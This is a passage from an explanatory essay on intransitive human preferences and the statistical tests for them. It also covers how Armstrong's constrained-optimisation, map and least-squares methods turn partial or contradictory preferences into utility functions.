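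Noise can also produce a cycle in a summary of many people's answers. A common clustering method sorts people into groups and summarises each group by its majority answer on each pair. De Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio (2025), in *Extracting preference relations from data*, warn that these majority answers can form a cycle because of noise or Condorcet's paradox. They instead require each summary to be a transitive ranking. This worked better in simulations where the true preferences were transitive, but whether real people's preferences are transitive is in dispute.

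### Two tests of transitivity

Most researchers now ask people to make the same choice many times. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x over y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that p(x, z) be at least 1/2 whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) both are. A person meets this condition if she has one fixed ranking and chooses against it less than half the time on every pair.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain what is wrong with this test by describing two academic advisers. A student called Jim keeps offering his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 20 cases out of 30. It turns out that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive every day, but it changes from day to day. (The woman in the previous section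 who consulted one of three rankings at random had the same choice probabilities.)

For people like Jim's adviser, the right test is the triangle inequality:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone always follows a transitive ranking, but the ranking varies. It puts x below y with probability 1 − p(x, y), and y below z with probability 1 − p(y, z). The rest of the time it puts x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. So p(x, z) is at least p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1, which is the same inequality rearranged. Ranyard and colleagues note that, conversely, with up to five options, if every set of three satisfies the inequality, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choice probabilities.

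Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C only 70 per cent. The adviser passes the first test and fails the second. If he always followed some ranking, even if it changed from one choice to the next, he would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. But he could have a single ranking that puts A first, B second and C third, and make mistakes 10 per cent of the time on each of the first two choices and 30 per cent of the time on the third.

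The last two rows of the table use the choices of the student from Tversky's experiment who appeared in the previous section.

| Person and options | p(x, y) | p(y, z) | p(x, z) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser: A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | 1.00, passes |
| Bob's adviser: A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | passes | 1.10, fails |
| Tversky's student: a, c, e | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | fails | 1.15, fails |
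| Tversky's student: a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 | passes | 0.90, passes |

Weak stochastic transitivity therefore allows for mistakes but not changes of mind, and the triangle inequality does the reverse. Someone with transitive preferences can fail both tests if she makes mistakes and also changes her mind. Someone whose preferences form a cycle in one direction half of the time and in the opposite direction the other half passes both, because all three probabilities are 1/2.

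The tests also differ in how much they exclude. If the three probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1, they would pass the first test three quarters of the time and the second two thirds of the time. With five options there are ten sets of three, and random probabilities would be much less likely to pass on all ten.

### Tversky's students

Tversky gave 18 students a pretest with the five lotteries from the previous section. Eight of them mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries in the list, but the better chance of winning between the first and last. He predicted that these eight would violate weak stochastic transitivity and invited them back. They chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other choices mixed in, and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money in each session. Tversky reported significant violations for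 five of the eight.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. When they corrected it, only one violation remained. Ranyard and colleagues later used more accurate methods and found violations for three of the eight. They found that two of these three violate the triangle inequality. The third, the student in the table, has a sum of 1.15 for a, c and e, which is over the limit. But with only 20 choices per pair, a person whose true probabilities satisfy the inequality could easily get such a result.

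In 2011 Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, many designed to produce intransitive choices. Their tests rejected the triangle inequality about 5 per cent of the time, which is the rate of false rejections expected if it always held. They concluded that preferences appear to be generally transitive. Ranyard and colleagues saw less support for transitivity in some of these results. In three of the datasets, 9 per cent of participants failed the triangle inequality at a level that chance should produce at most 2 per cent of the time.

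Regenwetter and colleagues also object to measuring intransitivity by counting cycles. Suppose someone prefers the higher of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three options. If it is that she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles. In both cases, reversing that one preference would give a perfect ranking.

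### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suggested that earlier experiments had found few cycles because researchers had no theory for choosing which lotteries to use. They based 11 sets of three lotteries on a probability puzzle in which each option is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last is more likely than not to beat the first. A hundred students at the University of Warwick made every choice twice, with another task in between.

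The share of students whose choices formed a cycle ranged from 4 per cent to 60 per cent, depending on the lotteries. In most sets it was between 15 and 30 per cent, which random answers could explain. But in one set, 59 per cent of students chose in a cycle the first time and 60 per cent the second. Its lotteries were £10 for certain, a two-thirds chance of £15 (otherwise £3), and a one-third chance of £27 (otherwise £5).

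Both results are higher than the usual transitive models allow. A fixed ranking with the same error rate on every pair produces cycles at most 25 per cent of the time, and a changing ranking at most a third of the time. (Butler and Pogrebna put the second limit at 8/27, which leaves out the 1/27 chance of a cycle in the opposite direction.) If error rates can differ between pairs, someone who always answers correctly about A and B and about B and C, but guesses about A and C, will produce a cycle half of the time. Such a person would be unusual, since the first and last options in a ranking ought to be the easiest to tell apart. Both results are still above 50 per cent, but with 100 students the difference is only about two standard errors.

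The most common cycle in this set ran opposite to the one in the puzzle. Students preferred the £10 to the chance of £15, the chance of £15 to the chance of £27, and the chance of £27 to the £10. Butler and Pogrebna had expected that cycles might run either way. Still, the puzzle was more useful for finding lotteries that produce cycles than for explaining the cycles.

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, has argued for years that nobody can interpret such results without measuring error rates. His true-and-error model estimates these rates from repeated choices. Suppose a person answers each question twice in one session, and her two answers differ 18 per cent of the time. If her preferences stay the same during the session and she makes mistakes with probability e, her answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so e is 10 per cent. At that rate, a person with a transitive ranking has less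 than a 1 per cent chance of giving the same cycle twice, while a person whose true preferences form that cycle has a 53 per cent chance. Counting repeated cycles therefore helps researchers estimate how many people have cyclic preferences.

In Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic set of lotteries, 26 per cent of students gave the same cycle both times, compared with about 3 per cent expected from random answers. In the other ten sets, between 1 and 17 per cent did. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum replied that people whose preferences vary and who make errors could have produced these choices. Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) used the same type of lotteries but presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, to estimate each person's error rates separately.

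Other experiments using this model have found few true cycles. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum asked 220 people to judge each problem four times and estimated that about 3 per cent of preferences were intransitive. *Risky decision making* describes a test for cycles that might arise if people noticed that one lottery was plainly better than another in simple comparisons but missed this in complicated ones. Very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. The lotteries in its main example offer two or three different prizes, whereas Tversky's pay one prize or nothing, so the result doesn't rule out cycles among Tversky's lotteries.

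### Are the same people cyclic twice?

If cycles were only noise, people who cycled in one test would be no more likely than others to cycle in the next. Ranyard and colleagues checked this in Tversky's experiment and three replications, using either a pretest or a second set of choices by the same people. The evidence strongly supported a model with violations of weak stochastic transitivity for 20 of the 29 people they predicted would show them, but for only 5 of the 31 they predicted would not.

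They then combined these four datasets with a fifth. Of the 116 participants in the five studies, 26 took only a pretest, which leaves 90 with usable data. Ranyard and colleagues compared several models for each person, including the two tests above and the rules from the previous section that weigh or ignore differences between lotteries. For 41 people, the best-supported model violates weak stochastic transitivity. For 26 of those 41, it also violates the triangle inequality, so changes of mind alone would not explain their choices.

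Even if none of the 26 untested people would have produced a cycle, the share would still be 41 out of 116, or 35 per cent. This is much higher than Birnbaum's 3 per cent, but all five studies used lotteries that Tversky had designed to produce cycles, and a person counts as cyclic if their choices form a cycle in just one set of three lotteries. So we can't use the 35 per cent to estimate how many people have cyclic preferences about jobs or apartments.

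### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues wanted a test that would not depend on any particular model of errors. They start from the well-established findings that people make more mistakes and take longer to choose when two options are close in value. Mistakes therefore tend to be slow, so an apparent cycle made up entirely of quick choices is less likely to be the result of mistakes.

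Suppose a woman chooses between x and y 20 times and picks x 12 times, which is weak evidence that she prefers x. Her response times can strengthen it. Suppose she picked x in five of the six choices that took her less than a second, in nine of the 13 that took less than two seconds, and more often than y for any other time limit we set. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if x leads at every time limit, she prefers x on average, however the errors are distributed.

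In their model, v(x, y) is the strength of her preference for x over y. Each time she chooses, a random error shifts it to a momentary strength m. She picks x if m is positive and y if it is negative, and the further m is from zero, the faster she chooses. The errors must average zero, but they can be lopsided and can differ from pair to pair. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. She picks x before a given deadline when m is above some level c, and picks y before the same deadline when m is below −c.
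2. If x is ahead at every deadline, then for every c, m is above c at least as often as it is below −c.
3. The average of m equals the probability that m is above c, added up over all positive c, minus the probability that m is below −c, added up in the same way. By step 2, this can't be negative.
4. Since the errors average zero, the average of m is v(x, y). So v(x, y) is at least zero.

If x is ahead at some deadlines and y at none, the preference for x is strict. If x is ahead at some deadlines and y at others, the method gives no conclusion.

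Jim's adviser is not a counterexample to this test. Suppose a person has a different utility function each day. Her strengths of preference close each day, so their averages close too, just as a group's strengths close if each member's do. Averages that close can't form a strict cycle, so if the test finds one, transitive preferences that change from day to day do not explain it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people chose between 20 pairs of lotteries 12 times in each of four conditions, or 960 choices per person. The conditions varied how the lotteries were displayed and whether choices had a four-second limit. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner chose between ten pairs of lotteries 20 times each, always with a four-second limit. In both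 experiments, people received real money for some of their choices.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Potential cycles per person | 95 | 306 |
| Share violating weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Share of those violations in which every choice was fast | 54.38% | 90.25% |
| Share of potential cycles where the method settles every pair | 20.82% | 54.25% |
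| Share of settled cycles that are truly nontransitive | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of all violations confirmed as truly nontransitive | 19.24% | 39.58% |

(A choice counts as fast here if the person's average time for it was below her own median. The two figures of 19.24 per cent are a coincidence.)

The method separates two participants in the second experiment whose choices look alike. One chose around a cycle with frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, and the other with frequencies of 65, 90 and 60 per cent, so both violate weak stochastic transitivity. For one of the first participant's three pairs, neither option was ahead at every deadline, so the cycle might be noise. All three of the second participant's preferences passed this test, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count that cycle as genuine.

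Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that the method confirms roughly 4 per cent of all potential cycles in the first experiment and 6 to 8 per cent in the second. These figures are lower bounds on real cycles, since the method leaves many pairs unsettled. Among the cycles it settles, about 19 per cent are nontransitive in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second, close to the overall violation rates of 21 and 15 per cent. If noise caused most of the violations, removing the noisiest pairs should have lowered this share sharply.

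Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also considered whether fatigue or time pressure could explain the results. They found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the sessions, or between choices with and without a time limit. Participants missed the limit only about 1 per cent of the time.

They call their evidence conclusive, which seems a little strong. The proof is about a person's true choice frequencies and response times, which the experiments can only estimate from a limited number of choices. The second participant's cycle includes a preference for one lottery over another expressed in 12 of 20 choices. Someone with no preference between the two would have about a one in four chance of choosing the first at least 12 times. The response times make an accidental result less likely, but they come from the same 20 choices.

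### How often do people really cycle?

The percentages in these studies look inconsistent partly because they measure different things. Ranyard and colleagues count people who have at least one cycle, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count cycles within each person. Both studies can be right that genuine cycles exist even if most preferences are transitive. Even with lotteries chosen to test transitivity, about four fifths of potential cycles satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and most of the violations could be noise.

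It is hard to explain all the cycles as noise. Some people produce them again in a second test, and some cycles consist of quick choices. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one a preregistered replication, that used the statistical approach Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People violated transitivity, though they differed widely, and they violated it much less when the display helped them evaluate each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's idea that cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute.

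Someone collecting preferences to fit a utility function can therefore remove some cycles, but not all, by asking each question more times. Changing the display may remove more, but then it isn't obvious which set of answers represents the person's real preferences.

### Transitive choices whose strengths don't close

All of these tests concern the direction of a person's preferences, not their strength. Strengths never close around a genuine strict cycle, but they can also fail to close when a person passes the tests. Tversky's student passed both tests with lotteries a, b and c, but the strengths of his preferences among them, measured by log odds as before, fail to close by 2.0.

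In the data from Ranyard and colleagues, strengths of preference often seem not to close even when the ranking is transitive. For 26 of the 90 people, the best-supported model has the person favouring the larger prize, or the better chance, equally strongly in every pair. Someone who picks the larger prize 80 per cent of the time, whether the lotteries are neighbours or at opposite ends of the list, has a transitive ranking. But each of her strengths, measured in log odds, is 1.4, so every set of three lotteries fails to close by 1.4. (Some of these 26 may have chosen the same way every time, in which case log odds can't show how strong their preferences were.) Adding the 41 people whose best model contains strict cycles gives 67 of the 90 whose strengths probably don't close on this scale, unless some of the 26 were choosing at random.

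## How does constrained optimisation turn a preorder into a utility function?

A preorder doesn't record how strongly one option is preferred to another, so anyone who turns one into a utility function has to supply the sizes of the gaps. Armstrong's 2019 procedure makes the gaps between neighbouring options as close to equal as possible. It always gives exactly one answer, but that answer includes rankings the person never made, and it can change if someone describes the same options in finer detail.

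### Separate chains

*Toy model piece #1* begins with preorders made up of separate chains, such as the one for smiling, where worlds in different chains are not ranked against each other. In a chain of n + 1 worlds, numbered from 0 for the worst to n for the best, world k gets the utility 2k − n, so neighbouring worlds are 2 apart and the average is 0. For example, a chain of four worlds has utilities −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world that is incomparable with every other gets 0.

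Armstrong centred the chains because a preference that orders ten worlds shouldn't make all ten better, or all ten worse, than the worlds it doesn't mention. But the formula still assigns numbers to those other worlds, so it ranks them anyway. For the three jobs from earlier, where B was unranked, the formula gives A −1, B 0 and A+ 1, which is one of the five ways to fill the gaps.

Armstrong called separate chains the sensible case and expected other shapes to be rare. One reader objected to the name, with some reason, since the pattern breaks whenever two worlds are both worse than a third but not ranked against each other. The woman's ranking of clerk, baker, teacher and nurse also breaks it, because she ranks baking and teaching above clerking but hasn't compared them with each other.

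### The general procedure

For other preorders, Armstrong's procedure has five steps:

1. Merge tied options into groups, as described earlier for the Australian cities, so that no cycles remain. From here on, each group counts as one option.
2. Find the links. A link is a pair w ≺ w′ with nothing strictly between them.
3. Divide the options into components, and let n be the number of links in a component.
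4. Within each component, choose the utilities that minimise g(U), the sum of (U(w′) − U(w))² over all links, subject to three conditions:
   - If w ≺ w′, then U(w) ≤ U(w′).
   - The differences U(w′) − U(w) over all links add up to 2n.
   - The utilities add up to 0.
5. Give every original option the utility of its group.

The second condition requires the average difference across a link to be 2. Without it, the minimum would be zero, with every option tied. The third condition fixes the centre of the utilities, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any difference.

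It may not be obvious why minimising squares should produce equal steps. If d is the difference across a link, then (d − 2)² = d² − 4d + 4. Adding this up over n links whose differences total 2n gives

Σ(d − 2)² = Σd² − 8n + 4n = Σd² − 4n.

The two sums differ only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The procedure therefore brings the differences as close to 2 as possible, measured by squared error.

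Every difference can be exactly 2 in any component whose links don't form a loop. On a chain, this gives the simple formula again. The four jobs have two links, from clerk to baker and from clerk to the tied pair of teacher and nurse. The solution gives clerk −4/3 and the other three 2/3 each, so baker now ties with teacher and nurse.

*Toy model piece 2* has a larger example of this kind, with 101 possible worlds in which anywhere from 0 to 100 people are smiling. Someone finds it creepy when 95 or more people smile. She considers each of those worlds worse than every world with fewer smiles, and doesn't rank the other 95 worlds against each other. If we shift the utilities so that the best is 0, those 95 worlds all get 0, and the six creepy ones get −2, −4 and so on down to −12.

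### Two paths of different lengths

Steps can't all be equal when two paths between the same options have different numbers of links. Suppose a woman ranks five options. She places x between the bottom and top options. She also places y and z between them, with z above y, but she hasn't ranked x against y or z.

Steps of 2 would put the top 4 above the bottom by the path through x, and 6 above it by the path through y and z. Going up through x and back down through z and y gives 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the cycle does not close. Armstrong's procedure resolves the conflict like this:

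1. Let D be the difference between top and bottom. The differences along each path add up to D, so the five links together add up to 2D. The second condition requires them to add up to 10, so D = 5.
2. The sum of squares is smallest when the steps along each path are equal. The path through x has two steps of 2.5, and the path through y and z has three steps of 5/3.
3. The utilities must add up to zero, which puts the bottom at −2.5 and the top at 2.5.

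| Option | Utility | Step up from the option below on its path |
|---|---|---|
| top | 2.5 | 2.5 from x, 5/3 from z |
| z | 5/6 | 5/3 |
| x | 0 | 2.5 |
| y | −5/6 | 5/3 |
| bottom | −2.5 | none |

The solution ranks x above y and below z, although the person never compared x with either. It does so only because x is halfway up one path, while y is a third of the way up the other and z is two thirds of the way up.

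The cycle fails to close because the procedure assigns the same strength to every link. The failure doesn't come from her judgements either, since she gave no strengths, and the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for bottom, x, y, z and top would respect everything she said. Armstrong told Holmes that his method could be seen as getting as close as possible to closed cycles, and it does so by approximating these assigned strengths. "As close as possible" also depends on the fixed total. Without that condition, the utilities with differences closest to 2 would put top and bottom 4.8 apart instead of 5.

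### Why there is only one solution

Some function always meets the three conditions. We can construct one by taking the counts from the first section, which respect the order, then rescaling them to give the right total and shifting them to average zero. Among the functions that meet the conditions, one has the smallest sum of squares.

Armstrong sketches an argument that the smallest is unique, using the matrix of second derivatives of g. The same thing can be shown with an average. Suppose U and V both reached the minimum. Let M be the function halfway between them, which also meets all three conditions. If U has a difference of a across some link and V has b, then M has (a + b)/2, and

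((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

Summing over the links gives g(M) = ½(g(U) + g(V)) − ¼ Σ(a − b)². Since g(M) can't be below the minimum, a = b on every link. The links connect the whole component, so U and V differ by a constant. U and V each sum to zero, so that constant is zero and U = V.

The proof shows that Armstrong's conditions pick out one function. It gives no reason to think that the person's preferences do.

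### A strict preference can become a tie

Under the first condition, a better option can't have a lower utility, but a strictly better option can have the same utility, and in some preorders it does.

One preorder has 13 options, with q directly above p. Three options, not ranked against each other, lie between the bottom and p, and another three lie between q and the top. The last three lie between the bottom and the top but are incomparable with everything else. There are 19 links, so the differences must add up to 38. The solution puts the bottom at −19/6, the top at 19/6, and both p and q at 0.

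The long way up, through p and q, has five links and would need a height of 10 for equal steps, while the short ways have two links and would need a height of 4. Some step on the long way therefore has to shrink. The step from p to q appears only once in the sum of squares, while every other step on the long way appears three times because there are three parallel options at that stage. Shrinking the step from p to q reduces the height with the smallest increase in the sum, so that step shrinks to zero. If we add a fourth short way up, the minimum without the first condition would put p above q, and the condition then holds them level.

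Changing ≤ to < in the condition would not help, because the sum could keep shrinking as p and q approached the tie, without ever reaching a minimum. Requiring a positive minimum gap between p and q would work, but someone would have to choose its size.

### Near-duplicate worlds

Holmes called the procedure "a really neat trick", but he worried about how finely one divides up the worlds. His example starts with two chains, A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ D and X ≺ Y ≺ Z. He then adds two worlds, X′ and X″, that differ from X only in the position of one atom, with the extremely weak preferences X″ ≺ X′ ≺ X.

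| World | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| X″ | not listed | −4 |
| X′ | not listed | −2 |
| X | −2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 4 |

Z was below D and is now above it, although neither has changed. If the person were exactly indifferent between the three versions of X, the versions would form one group and Z would stay at 2. Even a slight preference between them makes each version count as a full step.

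This can also happen within a single component. In the example with five links, suppose we add two near-copies of x, each slightly better than the last and both below the top. The path through x now has four links, and the value of x falls from 0 to −1.75. y's value falls only to about −1.17, so x is now below y.

Armstrong answered this objection with his rule of equal weights within each partial preference. The rule moves the preferences about atoms into a separate partial preference with a very low weight. The original utilities would stay the same, and the separate preference would add a tiny correction.

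This keeps Z below D, but taken literally it would put X′ almost 2 above X, though the person prefers X. The first preference now leaves out X′ and X″, so they both get 0 while X gets −2, and a tiny correction can't make up that difference. To avoid this, the first preference would have to rank the three versions of X as tied, and someone would have to notice beforehand that they are near-duplicates. Holmes asked whether the reply only postponed the work until the partial preferences were combined, and Armstrong agreed that it did.

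### Good worlds and bad worlds

A reader of *Toy model piece #1* raised a different problem, which arises when two chains have no worlds in common. One partial preference might be that when everyone has food, water and shelter, more social connection is better. Another might be that for someone living in extreme poverty, a country with a good safety net is better. The procedure gives each chain an average utility of zero, so on average it assigns extreme poverty the same utility as having every basic need met.

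Armstrong's answer was to add a third, explicit preference for having one's needs met over extreme poverty. He said that the utilities from a single partial preference were only parts of the total, and that unless other preferences affected how the parts combined, the only reasonable way to combine them was a weighted sum.

The third preference has to be strong enough, though. Suppose there are two worlds of each kind:

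| World | First two preferences added | Third preference | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs met, much social connection | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| needs met, little social connection | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| poverty, good safety net | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| poverty, no safety net | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With equal weights, poverty with a safety net ties with having all one's needs met but little company. The third preference puts them in the right order only if it has more weight than the other two. This seems easy to arrange here, where everybody knows the right order, but it would be harder with thousands of partial preferences, where nobody could check which chains still needed a comparison.

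Armstrong later found the same effect in his own example of a robot that sorts objects from a conveyor belt. For one type of object, the robot had preferences between positions on the belt but none between the belt and the floor. Because the values for the belt had to average zero, some positions were valued above the floor. Armstrong remarked that the common-sense approach would have been to start at zero and make each later position a loss.

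Holmes, too, was uncomfortable with centring each component on zero, since adding copies of its worlds can move the whole component up or down. But he accepted that a single utility function requires some choice about where to place each component, and thought Armstrong's was probably the best.

Unranked worlds can also affect how much a partial preference counts when the utility functions are added. In *Toy model piece 2*, Armstrong first divides each utility function by the gap between its best world and its average world. A simple preference for more smiles gives a world with n smiling people the utility 2n − 100, so the gap is 100. For the preference against creepy worlds, 95 of the 101 worlds tie for best, so the gap is only 42/101, or about 0.42. After the division, each smile beyond the 94th adds 0.02 on the first preference and subtracts about 4.8 on the second. With equal weights,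 the best world therefore has 94 people smiling, and it stays the best until the weight of the second preference falls to about 0.4 per cent of the first. Armstrong considered it acceptable for a preference that rules out only a few worlds to count so strongly against them. But if more worlds tied for best, the gap would shrink and the preference would become stronger still, even if the person felt the same about creepy smiling.

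Simple addition was soon abandoned. *Toy model piece #5*, from September 2019, gives an example where it fails. Five preferences of equal weight put A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. Adding them gives A and B the same utility, even though the only direct comparison between the two favours A.

### Weighting links by strength

Holmes suggested another way to handle near-duplicates, which keeps the three conditions but divides each squared difference by the strength of the preference. The procedure would then minimise the sum of (U(w′) − U(w))²/s, where s is the strength of the preference for w′ over w. Armstrong thought the formula had good properties.

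On a chain, constrained optimisation makes the utility difference across each link proportional to that link's strength. If one link had a higher ratio of difference to strength than another, moving a little of its difference to the other link would reduce the sum being minimised.

Weighting preferences by strength makes the result worse in the atoms example if the conditions stay unchanged. Suppose the two preferences about atoms have a strength of nearly zero, and the preferences for Y over X and Z over Y have a strength of 1. The chain still has four links, so its differences must still add up to 8. The differences for the two weak links are almost zero, which leaves about 4 for each of the others. The three versions of X get about −2.4, Y gets 1.6, and Z gets 5.6, compared with 4 for Z without the weights.

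The obvious fix is to make the total twice the sum of the strengths instead of twice the number of links. The steps to Y and Z are then about 2 again, and Z gets 2.8, just below D's 3. But every copy of X still affects the average, so with five versions of X instead of three, Z would get about 3.1 and overtake D again. Centring each chain on the midpoint between its best and worst worlds would fix this case, since copies of X wouldn't move the midpoint. Holmes said his formula had many variants, and he might have chosen one like this.

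### One-to-one maps

*Toy model piece #4* defines a preference more narrowly, as a one-to-one map l that takes each world x in some set to a worse world l(x). Armstrong adopted this definition because preorders allowed too many structures. For a preference for chocolate ice cream over a kick in the groin, l replaces the ice cream with the kick. For a preference for larger populations, l removes one person.

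Because l is one-to-one, no two worlds lead to the same worse world. Following l downwards from any world, or backwards up from it, therefore gives a path that never branches. Either it stops at both ends, which makes it a chain, or it returns to its start, which makes it a cycle. Armstrong assigns utilities to each separately:

- In a chain, worlds n steps apart differ by n. In a chain of m worlds, he then divides by m − 1, so that the best world is exactly 1 above the worst.
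- In a cycle, all worlds get the same utility.

No optimisation is necessary, because a single map never has two paths of different lengths. Because every chain is scaled to the same height, splitting a world into near-duplicates also can't make a chain taller, though it still moves the worlds in between. Armstrong notes that an idyllic village can hold perhaps thousands of people and a star-spanning civilisation vastly more. Since each chain has a height of 1, one extra person is, oddly, worth far more in the village than in the civilisation.

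The map l records the direction of a strict cycle, which a preorder loses. For the woman who thinks Australian cities get nicer clockwise along the coast, l takes each city to the one before it. For the woman who thinks they get nicer anticlockwise, l goes the other way. Their utility functions are still identical, with all six cities tied. A reader pointed out that the maps could be defined as a special type of preorder, made up only of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed that the two were equivalent and said that maps felt closer to what people have in their minds. However, the equivalence holds only for chains, because a preorder doesn't record which way a cycle runs.

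Maps can express less than preorders in other respects. Another reader of *Toy model piece #4* asked how to represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. Since l can't take one world to two, this requires two partial preferences, one for each comparison. The example with five links also needs two maps, one for the path through x and one for the path through y and z. The cycle closes only because Armstrong's rule scales both paths to the same height, with the top 1 above the bottom. This puts x at 1/2, y at 1/3 and z at 2/3, which is the earlier solution on a different scale, so x still ranks between y and z.

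The maps move conflicts from individual partial preferences to the step that combines them. *Toy model piece #5* combines them by minimising squared errors over all the partial preferences at once, and still gives the same average to groups of worlds that no preference connects. By April 2021, *A possible preference algorithm* gave each partial preference a real number for its strength and fitted those numbers by least squares, without requiring the result to respect any order.

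## How is a utility function fitted to strengths that contradict one another, and what is left over?

The usual method is least squares, which chooses the utilities whose differences come closest to the stated strengths. When strengths contradict one another around a cycle, least squares spreads the contradiction over every comparison in it, so it can weaken, erase or reverse judgements the person was quite sure of. The residual is the part of the stated strengths that the fitted utilities do not reproduce.

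### Sharing out a contradiction

Suppose a woman prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. Her strengths sum to 6 around the cycle, so no utility function reproduces all three. Least squares picks the U that minimises

Σ w(x, y) · (s(x, y) − (U(x) − U(y)))²,

where the sum counts each compared pair once, and w(x, y) is a positive weight that says how much the comparison matters. For now, let every weight be 1, and write r(x, y) for the residual s(x, y) − (U(x) − U(y)).

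1. Raising U(A) slightly lowers r(A, B) and r(A, C) by the same amount. At the minimum this can't reduce the sum of squares, so A's residuals must add up to zero. Since r(A, C) = −r(C, A), it follows that r(A, B) = r(C, A).
2. The same argument for B gives r(B, C) = r(A, B), so all three residuals around the cycle are equal.
3. Differences in utility cancel around a cycle, so the residuals sum to 6, as the strengths do. Each residual is therefore 2.

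| Judgement | Stated strength | Fitted difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The fit puts A one unit above both B and C. It keeps her first preference at a third of its strength, turns the second into a tie, and reverses the third. The transitive closure would have tied all three options. Least squares does better here only because her strengths differ. If all three had been 1, it would also have tied all the options.

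Unequal weights divide the contradiction unevenly among the comparisons. If she is surer about A and B, and we give that comparison a weight of 4, the fit reduces its strength by only 2/3 and the other two by 8/3 each. A is then 7/3 above B, but C is 2/3 above B, so the fit now reverses her preference for B over C. Statistical uses of the method often base the weights on the amount of data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which ranks language models by their results against one another, suggests weighting each pair by the number of comparisons.

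When she has compared every pair and the weights are equal, each option's utility is the average of its strengths against all n options, counting 0 against itself. A gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B gets (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C gets (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Jiang and colleagues show that for voters' complete rankings this gives the same order as the Borda count, which scores options by their positions, as in the vote on snake bites, drowning and arrows. When some comparisons are missing, the averages no longer work, and we have to solve one balance equation for each option. Researchers now call this more general method HodgeRank.

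### Armstrong's energy rule

Armstrong's first way of combining partial preferences failed because it worked like the average but ignored the missing comparisons, so an option could rise just because it was compared with more things that are worse. *Toy model piece #5* gives an example in which five preferences of weight 1 put A over B and C, and B over C, D and E. Each preference adds 1/2 to the better option and takes 1/2 from the worse one. A scores 1 for beating two options, and B also scores 1, for beating three and losing to A. Adding a preference for B over a sixth option, F, would lift B above A.

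Armstrong also thought addition made the gap between A and C too large. The preferences for A over B and for B over C create a gap of 1. The direct preference for A over C raises it to 2, though the other two preferences already implied that A ranks above C.

In his replacement, each partial preference sets a target distance between its options, and the "energy" is the squared error. For the five preferences, the best fit puts A 2/3 above B, B 2/3 above C, and D and E each 1 below B. Without the direct comparison of A with C, the gap between them would be 2. That comparison has a target of 1, so the fitted gap is 4/3.

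Energy minimising is therefore the same basic method as HodgeRank, but Armstrong uses the weight of a preference to set both the distance and how much the error counts. He weights the error because he thinks people usually don't mind much if a weak preference is overridden. He also averages the error within each partial preference, so that one with many comparisons doesn't dominate.

Using the weight twice changes the answer in the 3, 2, 1 case. If each judgement is a separate partial preference, the fit lowers the strongest by 12/11, the next by 18/11 and the weakest by 36/11. This puts A about 1.9 above B, and B about 0.4 above C. The fit keeps the direction of her two stronger preferences and reverses the weakest.

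Armstrong's sorting robot, from the previous section, has a milder conflict. It prefers an object in the right bin to one in the wrong bin by 20, but it prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the wrong bin by 12. The energy rule puts the right bin 10.46 above the floor and the wrong bin 10.46 below it. With equal weights, both distances would be 10.67.

The procedure for preorders in *Toy model piece #1* gives a least-squares fit to a strength of 2 on every link, rescaled to the required total, provided its order condition doesn't affect the solution. Let the d's be the utility differences across the n links. If we can rescale them freely, the smallest possible squared error is 4n − 4(Σd)²/Σd². With Σd fixed, this error is smallest when Σd² is smallest, and the procedure minimizes Σd². In the example with two paths of different lengths, least squares put the top 4.8 above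 the bottom, and multiplying the utilities by 25/24 gives Armstrong's 5.

### How much is lost?

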